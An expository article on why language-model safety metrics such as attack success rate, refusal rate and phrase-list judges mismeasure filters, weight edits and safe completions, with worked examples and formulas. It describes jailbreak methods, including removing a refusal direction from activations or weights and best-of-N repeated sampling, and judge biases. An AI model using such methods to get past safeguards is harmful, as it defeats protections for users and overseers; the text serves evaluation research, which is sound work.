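# Safety metrics that assume one kind of intervention

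## What does it mean for a safety metric to assume one kind of intervention?

A safety metric for a language model measures how often the model, or the product around it, does something its developers want to prevent. Many common metrics grew out of one simple situation, in which someone asks a chatbot for harmful help, the chatbot either complies or says that it can't, and an evaluator counts the outcomes. Researchers use these counts to compare models and to compare interventions, which are changes that developers make to a model or the system around it to make it safer.

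A metric assumes one kind of intervention when it tracks what people care about only if safety is achieved in one particular way. The clearest case is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. Nearly all of the trained model's harmless replies to such requests contain an apology, and its harmful replies rarely do, so counting the replies without an apology is an easy way to measure harm. But if the developers then put a filter in front of the model, a blocked request may return an empty string, which the metric counts as harmful because it contains no apology. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that most studies of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) equate safety with refusing harmful requests, although more and more researchers question this.

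### Where interventions act

Surveys classify interventions differently. *SoK* (2025) separates the detection of bad inputs and outputs from methods that rewrite inputs, train the model or control its output, while *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) groups interventions by level (data, prompt, internal representation and decoding). For measurement, it is useful to classify interventions by where the change happens, because that largely determines what an evaluator can observe.

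The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Developers can remove dangerous material before the model learns from it, and a model that never saw the material may answer badly rather than refuse. Developers can also change the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Refusal training does this, as does unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge after the model has learned it. Researchers can also edit the weights directly. For example, *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scales the components of a model that take part in detecting harm and refusing.

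Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes text, and researchers can change those and leave the weights alone. The line between the two is thinner than it sounds. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction r̂ in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that governs refusal. Removing it from every activation x,

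x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx,

made the models comply with harmful requests. Applying the same subtraction once to each weight matrix W that feeds those activations, W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, has an identical effect. (This makes a model less safe, but adding the direction to the activations has the opposite result, and the models then refuse even questions about yoga.) So two systems can behave identically while only one of them has altered weights, and any score that depends on inspecting weights could tell them apart for no good reason.

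Developers can also write instructions into a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages, and these instructions can have a large effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time with the one Anthropic uses in its own app.

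Filters sit outside the model. An input filter inspects the request, an output filter inspects the reply, and either may itself be a language model (a guard model). Real filters do not always fit this description. To detect cyberattacks, Anthropic runs a probe that reads Fable 5's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, whose output helps determine whether to block it.

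The last place is the system that carries out a model's actions, such as running code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action before the task continues. When the model is used through the programming interface (API), the task stops.

Deployed systems now combine these interventions. For a single model, OpenAI lists trained refusals, activation classifiers, system-level classifiers, later misuse detection and the task-stopping monitor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar mixture as "defense in depth". A metric that works for only one layer will mismeasure part of what such a system does, and will mismeasure more each time the developer moves work to another layer.

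### The basic metrics

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. With n harmful requests q₁, …, qₙ and one reply yᵢ to each,

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ J(qᵢ, yᵢ),

where the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. J may be a person, a rule or another model. Despite the name, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate counts goals and not attacks: twenty attempts at one request yield at most one success. Note also that harm appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only through J.

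The refusal rate is the share of requests that a judge counts as declined by the system. Evaluators choose which parts of the system can count as refusing. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) counts a refusal when the model writes a refusing reply or when a guard labels the input unsafe, but another evaluator might count only the model's replies. Refusal rates are still a headline result for the newest models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% of requests did not necessarily receive harmful help.

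Over-refusal means declining or blocking harmless requests. Anthropic measures it as the share of benign prompts that the model declined to engage with, and reports 0.01% for Fable 5 through the API without a system prompt. But Fable 5's filters can hand a request to a weaker model, and if the weaker model answers it, the request hasn't been declined. Anthropic counts these events separately as "fallbacks", and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks. The over-refusal rate can therefore be near zero even if the filters flag many harmless questions.

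The cheapest way to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded is to check the reply against a list of refusal phrases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) prints such a list, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counts any reply with none of the phrases as a successful jailbreak. The method survives because it can label many replies instantly and for free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases to label about 215,000 replies. Arditi and colleagues also used a phrase list, but only for a refusal score. They used a guard model for a separate safety score, because phrase matching doesn't check whether a reply makes sense or contains anything harmful.

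### Four systems with the same amount of harm

In an invented example, four systems each receive the same 100 harmful requests, and each gives harmful help on 10 of them. They differ only in how they handle the other 90. The judge checks replies against a list of phrases, and neither the harmful replies nor the safe partial answers contain a listed phrase.

| System | Reply to the other 90 requests | Requests with harmful help | ASR from the phrase list |
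|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 10 | 10% |
| Filtered model | an empty string | 10 | 100% |
| Edited model | gibberish, after a weight edit | 10 | 100% |
| Partially answering model | the safe part of an answer | 10 | 100% |

The phrase list gives the right figure for the refusing model but is off by 90 points for the others. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that only refusal training works.

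These replies are all plausible. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) forced some of a Llama model's internal features to extreme values, which made the model write nonsense. Phrase matching and, more surprisingly, Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, counted examples of this nonsense as successful jailbreaks. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, whose instructions screen out irrelevant text, did not. Metrics can also misjudge safe answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm.

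Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how widely two judges can disagree about the same attack. They ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching, but 2.7% of the time according to a model that graded content. Translation therefore ranked first among the eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the model grader. Of 50 final replies they examined from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

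Some evaluators patch the phrase list. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction* counts a provider's block message, or any reply shorter than ten characters, as a refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, automatically count empty replies as refusals. Either patch would lower the filtered model's figure in the table from 100% to 10%, with no change to the model or the filter. The gibberish and the partial answers would stay at 100%, because the patch also assumes that a safe system returns a particular kind of output.

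### No value, a fixed value, a wrong value

Sometimes a metric has no value at all for an intervention. Ask what share of each system's refusals point the user to a safer alternative. The refusing model has 90 refusals to examine. The other three have none, so the share is zero divided by zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, met a less obvious version when they asked whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same cases. If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the correlation between their failures is

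ρ = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

and the denominator is zero as soon as one of them never fails. Such statistics are then, in their words, "undefined, not small". They chose a weakly protected model as their main target for this reason. A test procedure can lack meaning in the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared defenses that read a disguised attack with defenses that got to read the plain request behind it. For a defense that only rewrites the prompt on its way to the model, the comparison makes no sense: handing it the plain request replaces the attack.

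In other cases the formula returns a number that cannot change. For the filtered model above, the score from the phrase list stays at 100% whether harmful replies fall from 10 to 0 or rise to 50. A fixed value is most misleading when it looks like a good result. Zhang and colleagues presented requests as images to two guard models that can only read text, so no part of any image reached them. Each model blocked 0 of 100 harmful requests, 0 of 100 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, and 0 of 100 ordinary ones. Judged on over-refusal alone, both models are perfect.

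A fixed value can also break a metric in a way that is hard to notice. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defenses for a question-answering system whose document store contains false material planted by an attacker. One defense ranks documents by trust and did not measurably reduce performance on clean questions. The setup guaranteed part of that result, because every legitimate document received the same trust score and so the score could not reorder them.

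Capability scores have this problem too. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not those filters, reached an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score would presumably be close to Opus 4.8's, however skilled the underlying model became. Anthropic sensibly reports the unfiltered model's score instead.

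An even harder case is a safeguard that Anthropic planned for the launch of Fable 5, against requests to help build rival frontier models. According to the original description, quoted in Willison (2026), it would have quietly made the model less effective by changing the prompt, the activations or a small set of weights, without refusing or switching to another model. The refusal rate would have been the same with or without it. Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback within days of the launch.

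In the remaining failure, the metric does respond to harm, but its error depends on the intervention. If half of the safe partial answers in the example contained the words "I cannot", the partially answering model would score 55%. It would still score 50% if none of its replies were harmful. A refusing model that gave harmful help on 40 requests would score 40%, so it would look safer while doing four times the harm.

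Something similar seems to happen with real weight edits. *From Detection to Refusal* scores its edits with both Llama Guard and a refusal template. On plain harmful requests to the model Guanaco, Llama Guard rated 58% of replies safe when only the "safety neurons" were scaled, and 38% when the detection and refusal components were scaled as well. With the template, the figures were 43% and 82%. The fuller edit is therefore 20 points worse by Llama Guard and 39 points better by the template. The gap could come from replies that open with a refusal and then help anyway, or from garbled refusals that Llama Guard flags as unsafe, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

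### Why the results table does not show it

Each cell in a results table holds one number, so the three failures look like ordinary results there. An undefined statistic becomes a dash, or its row is dropped. A fixed value looks like a very good or very bad score, and a bias looks like a difference between systems. Readers could spot the problem from the mix of replies behind the percentage, but averaging hides that mix.

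In the document-poisoning study, six of seven configurations met the target for a low attack success rate. Some kept the false documents out and answered nearly everything, while others refused most questions, which lowered accuracy on clean questions by 58 to 74 points. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, and none of the earlier defenses reviewed in the study were reported with the share of questions refused. The assumption can remain even when the metric uses a better judge. *REFLECTOR* (2026) drops phrase matching as brittle and uses two models to look for harm, but it still describes the harmless replies it counts as "rejections", so a safe partial answer would appear in its table as a refusal.

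Reporting the mix of interventions takes little extra work. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tests one filter, assigns each prompt exactly one of four outcomes: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. With the input filter on, the system turned away 27 harmless prompts from a standard over-refusal test. The filter accounted for 24 of these and the model for 3, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms knows which component to adjust. Fable 5 would need at least one more outcome, because the same filter decision leads to an answer from another model in Anthropic's apps and, by default, a block in the API.

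## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Jailbreak studies go beyond their data when they report that a judge marked more attacks on one system as successful and conclude that the system is less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to concluding from a clinical trial that a new treatment is better. Suppose 65% of patients on the new treatment live for three years, and only 40% of those on the standard treatment do. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment is better also assumes that the result applies to patients outside the trial and that survival is the right measure.

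A measured ASR is an estimate, and the quantity researchers want to know is its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own estimand accurately (measurement validity). For example, a drug trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help. A trial that lost track of deaths in one group would lack measurement validity.

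An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), advised against comparing ASRs across time, settings or systems in general. The later paper is more permissive because it treats the two conditions as sufficient, but they are hard to meet.

### The threat model

A threat model defines the quantity that an attack success rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues write the threat model as (s, 𝒟, 𝒞). The success criterion s(R; P) equals 1 if the reply R to the harmful request P really is the behavior that developers want to prevent, and 0 otherwise. Researchers rarely have access to this criterion, which works like an expert ruling on whether a reply breaks a policy, so they use the judge J instead. The goal distribution 𝒟 describes which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up, and the test prompts are a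 sample from it. The conditions 𝒞 cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources.

One more choice, the aggregation step, turns verdicts on single attempts into a verdict on each goal. If L(P) is the system's reply and the attacker gets one attempt, the estimand is

α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟.

If the attacker gets K attempts and any success counts, it becomes

α_K = Pr[s(L(P)ₖ; P) = 1 for at least one k ≤ K].

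Ideally, a comparison of interventions would change only L (the model with whatever surrounds it). In practice, the other parts can easily change too, often without anyone intending it.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as success. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recordings of AI agents under attack in two ways. It found that 21.7% of the 258 attack runs succeeded when judged by which tool the agent called, but only 1.2% when judged by what the agent passed to the tool. Few papers openly settle what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. The cutoff on a scoring scale can also change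 the ASR a lot. Using one set of scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when a 3 was enough to count as success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

A precise definition of undesirable behavior can still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining it as any reply containing the word "hibiscus".

The goal distribution causes trouble when the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. A widely cited benchmark study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. This matters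 for comparing interventions because such a test rewards over-refusal. If every answer counts as a successful attack, a filter that applied the policy perfectly would have an ASR of at least 20% on these ten requests, while a model that refuses anything political would have an ASR of 0%.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a fault that kept 39 of 43 attack texts from reaching the agent. An attack success rate computed over all 43 would be based mostly on attacks that never took place.

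### One attempt or 392

The main case study in Chouldechova and colleagues is about aggregation. It examines a 2023 paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The paper introduced one of them, Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The other, GCG, was an established method that adds an optimized string to the request. The paper reported attack success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that its own method was more effective.

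However, GCG got one reply per request. Generation Exploitation got eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection does only slightly worse than counting a success whenever any of the replies would pass. So the paper in effect compared a one-attempt rate with a best-of-392 rate. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

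1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but its success rate of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 is not evidence that it is. GCG tries 500 strings before settling on its final one, and a fairer test would have scored it on 392 of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 replies per request under every setting. For the 13B chat model, the one-attempt ASR stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any given attempt, but it also moved many from practically no chance of success to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

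This suggests that any attack with many attempts ought to beat a baseline of sending the plain request over and over. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on the 160 requests from the benchmark study. They took 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 0.88 on this model with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Many of the 160 requests are also harmless or borderline, so an ASR of 0.83 doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help on 83% of them. Still, if repeating the request does nearly as well as a sophisticated attack, it's hard to credit the attack with much.

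More generally, let θ be the chance that a given request succeeds on one attempt. Across all requests, the ASR after N independent attempts is

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᴺ].

With N = 1 this is just the average of θ. For larger N it depends on how θ is spread across requests, which the average doesn't reveal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread as a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which gives, for large N,

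ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N⁻ᵃ.

A small value of a means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the ASR climbs slowly with more attempts. From 100 attempts per request, the paper's preferred estimator predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly alters letters had a lower ASR than a trained attack model at one attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

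Rankings of defenses can flip for the same reason, and here the kind of intervention matters directly. In an invented example, a refusing model gives harmful help with probability 1% on every attempt, whatever the request. A fixed filter always misses the same 1% of requests and blocks the rest, and the model behind it complies with anything that gets through. An attacker tries each of 100 requests repeatedly, without changing the wording.

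| Defense | Chance of success per attempt | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 392 attempts | Expected harmful replies in 39,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | 1% for every request | 1% | 98% | 392 |
| Fixed filter | 100% for one request, 0% for the other 99 | 1% | 1% | 392 |

The two defenses have the same attack success rate at one attempt and differ by 97 points at 392 attempts, although they let through the same number of harmful replies. Which is safer depends on the threat. The filter is far better against someone who wants one particular thing and will keep asking, unless that is the thing the filter misses, in which case it gives no protection. If the concern is the total amount of harmful text, the two defenses are equally safe.

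Both figures in the 392-attempt column also depend on how the test is set up, as well as on the defense. If the developer sets the temperature to zero, the refusing model gives nearly the same reply each time, and its ASR falls back towards 1%. If the attacker rewords each request, some of the new versions may get past the filter, which would raise the filter's ASR. Repeating a prompt exactly helps an attacker against defenses that involve chance but hardly helps against fixed ones. An adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defense, would vary the prompt against a fixed filter instead of repeating it.

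### How the judge's errors enter the score

All of this assumes a perfect judge. A real judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. For one attempt per request, the expected ASR is the probability that the judge flags a reply, which splits into two cases:

E(ASR) = Pr(J = 1)
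= Pr(J = 1 | s = 1) · Pr(s = 1) + Pr(J = 1 | s = 0) · Pr(s = 0)
= TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard correction based on this relation to a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, which both have a true attack success probability of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet A has an expected ASR of 0.46 and B one of 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

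| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 · 0.76 + 0.5 · 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 · 0.76 + 0.5 · 0.16 = 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.30 = 0.60 |

The judge is more likely to flag replies from B, which accounts for the entire 14-point difference in ASR. Reporting only the judge's accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal the problem.

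It helps to rewrite the formula as

E(ASR) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

The measured ASR equals the false positive rate (FPR) when the true rate is zero, and it rises with the true rate at a slope of TPR − FPR. In the earlier example of four systems, the phrase list had a TPR and an FPR of 1 for the filtered model, so the slope was zero. For the refusing model, the TPR was 1 and the FPR was 0, so the measured ASR equaled the true rate.

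False positives inflate ASR most when the defense is good. Suppose a system gives harmful help on 1% of requests, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected ASR is 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%, so about 85% of the recorded successes are false positives. Suppose another defense is equally effective but returns a standard block message that the judge rarely misclassifies, which lowers the FPR to 1%. Its expected ASR is 1.89%, about a third of the first system's, only because its harmless replies are easier to recognize.

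### Why changing the style changes the errors

Interventions routinely change the wording of replies, as in the same example. This matters because there is good evidence that judges respond to style as well as content.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in other styles. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave every storytelling version the same label as its original. But the HarmBench judge missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% as stories, while its false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. With these rates and α = 0.5, the formula gives an ASR of 55% for the originals and 39% for the stories, so a change of style with no effect on harm would look like a 16-point improvement in safety. Llama Guard 3 was less sensitive to the change, with its miss rate falling from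 4% to 2% and its false positive rate rising from 12% to 18%.

Apologies are even more directly connected to refusal training. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 language models which of two replies was safer, when the replies were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. Most judges preferred the reply with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by more than 10 points with several judges. One judge, Command R, penalized the apology. A model that has learned to apologize before helping anyway could therefore be rated safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

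A judge can also count a refusal as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues ran the GCG attack on two Llama models and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight judges. By their human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often, on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. It flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labels counted as harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scores the reply without the request, and it can flag a refusal that names a bomb. A blank reply from a filter couldn't trigger this error. The HarmBench judge reversed the ranking, with 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, mainly because it missed misinformation from Llama 3, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels are a useful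 reference but not definitive, because they came from one annotator.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives on ASR. If a model never gives harmful help but varies its replies, and the judge independently flags 1% of them, then 392 attempts per request produce an ASR of 98%. If a filter instead returns the same message every time, a consistent judge has only one chance to be wrong. Real errors on replies to the same request are not independent, so the inflation should be smaller, but it does occur. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and the labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437. In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request had the highest ASR before adjustment for false positives and the lowest after it.

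The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, should be read with caution because one judge had already marked every labeled reply as a successful attack. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. The paper suggests that judges would do even worse on Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to produce nonsense when a request turns harmful, but it didn't test this or any other defense. The evidence that interventions shift a judge's error rates is strong, but it comes mostly from experiments with style, attacks and different models. Direct measurements for each kind of intervention would be better.

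### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from a sample of human-labeled replies. It works for systems A and B. The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B.

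Labeling one sample and reusing it for both systems saves money, but it can make the comparison worse. Correcting A with B's error rates gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60 ≈ 0.27, which widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing in real data, though the data came from biology exam questions rather than safety tests. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other. A judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident mistake, but the interval then ran from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. It was so wide because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was only 0.09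 for one of the models, and dividing by a number that small magnifies every error.

Fiedler suggests checking whether TPR − FPR is the same for both systems before sharing a correction, and describes this check as necessary but not sufficient. Systems A and B pass it, with a difference of 0.60 for both, yet the shared correction still fails. Anyone comparing a filter with a refusing model should therefore look at the two error rates separately. Equal error rates across systems are a form of measurement invariance. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each target system and each attack method, and by the same logic a model with a new filter or edited weights is a new target system. This requires many labels when a defense is good. If 1% of replies are harmful, 1,000 labels yield about ten harmful replies from which to estimate the TPR.

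### Attacks that go beyond prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to attackers who work through prompts. They expect measurement theory to be useful for studying attackers who can inspect the weights or fine-tune the model, but such attacks need a different setup. The framework can still handle a defense that edits weights, as long as the attacker only sends prompts. But an attacker with an open-weight model can run it without the filter or train the refusals away. It is then no longer obvious whether one attempt is a single reply or a training run followed by as many replies as the attacker likes.

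## How should a reply be scored that neither refuses nor gives harmful help?

Phrase matching divides replies into refusals and everything else. This worked when safety-trained models either declined in a few stock phrases or answered in full. But a model can also correct a false premise, give only the safe part of an answer, produce gibberish, get cut off by the length limit, or give instructions that don't work. None of these replies is a plain refusal or harmful help, and their scores depend heavily on the metric.

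### Phrase matching

Arditi and colleagues scored refusal with a phrase list and safety with Llama Guard 2. They justify using both scores with examples where the two disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 model replied that there is none and listed evidence that the Earth is round. The reply contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated it safe. An edited Qwen model replied that as an AI language model it couldn't help with an illegal request, then outlined how to carry it out. The phrase list counted that reply as a refusal, but Llama Guard rated it unsafe.

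*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts for both refusal and harm, and the two scores disagreed on 9,653 (about 11%). In 92% of the disagreements, the reply matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard 3 rated it safe. The paper therefore never infers one score from the other.

Lee and colleagues froze some of a model's layers so that fine-tuning on harmful examples couldn't change them. Fine-tuning on a hundred such examples cut the refusal rate to nearly zero with or without the freeze, so the defense looked useless by that measure. Yet the freeze raised from 7% to 30% the share of replies that didn't refuse but that Llama Guard still rated safe. Two thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning. The models may have become less harmful, or the warnings may have caused Llama Guard to rate harmful replies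 as safe.

Phrase matching also varies between papers. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) uses a list that includes "never", "is not", "dangerous" and "harmful", so a full harmful answer with one warning in it would count as a refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026) checks only the first 20 characters, though a manual inspection confirmed that this caught the refusals in its data. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares only the opening of a reply with standard refusals, so a model that apologizes and then fully answers a harmless question is counted as over-refusing. Two papers' "refusal rates" may therefore measure different things.

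All these methods can miss a refusal in unusual words. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, give the example of a model that responds to a prompt about self-harm by expressing worry and urging the user to seek help. The reply is clearly a refusal but contains no stock phrase. They used a second language model as the judge instead. It agreed with their phrase rule on 85% to 96% of replies, depending on the harmful benchmark, and the phrase rule tended to undercount refusals.

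### Safe completions

A better refusal detector doesn't help if developers no longer want models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Refusal training had taught earlier models to judge the intent behind a request, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about fireworks but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

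Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. One reward model gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious policy violations. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is, because s = 0, and a curt refusal earns little because its h is low, even though s = 1. The best reply to a risky question is therefore usually the most helpful one that stays within the policy. Explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives both count as helpful. Before this stage, OpenAI trains the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that redirects the user.

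OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. The old policy required models to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing, as well as requests that too closely resembled them. Under the new policy, models should avoid replies that would make harmful action materially easier, but they can give, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves operate. A judge that still applied the old policy would count some of GPT-5's intended replies as failures.

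OpenAI tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

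The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The first pair is better evidence about the training method, because the models in the second pair, o3 and GPT-5, differ in many other ways. In the first pair, helpfulness rose substantially and the share of safe replies changed little. The number of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the first pair and by half in the second. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but the reviewers didn't know the policy, so their ratings are a useful check on the automated graders, which apply the same kind of policy as the training.

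Safe completions break the link between refusal and safety. Let R, S and U be the shares of replies that refuse, help safely and help harmfully. They add up to 1, so

U = 1 − R − S.

Refusal training keeps the share of safe replies that don't refuse (S) small on harmful requests, so a higher refusal rate (R) is a reasonable sign of less harm. Safe-completion training raises S on purpose. Suppose it changes a model from R = 90%, S = 0% and U = 10% to R = 40%, S = 55% and U = 5%, where U is the share of replies that give harmful help. The refusal rate falls by 50 points even though the share of harmful replies halves.

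*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GPT-6-Luna had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.7% on direct harmful requests and refused 46.0% of them. DrugAgent, a scientific agent running on the same model, had an ASR of 1.3% but refused only 8.7%. The paper notes that the ASR and refusal rate come from different evaluators and don't show what the remaining replies contained. Those replies, about 90% of the total for DrugAgent, could be safe help, error messages or irrelevant text.

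Researchers have proposed better refusal metrics, but these can still count refusal as the only safe response. *RefusalBench* (2026) shows that ranking models by refusal rate on biology prompts is misleading. Kimi K2.6 refused most often overall but barely distinguished between prompts it should and shouldn't refuse. The paper's preferred metric is Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on prompts that deserve refusal minus the refusal rate on those that don't. J penalizes indiscriminate refusal, but a model that answered every prompt safely without refusing would score 0, the same as a model that answered every prompt harmfully.

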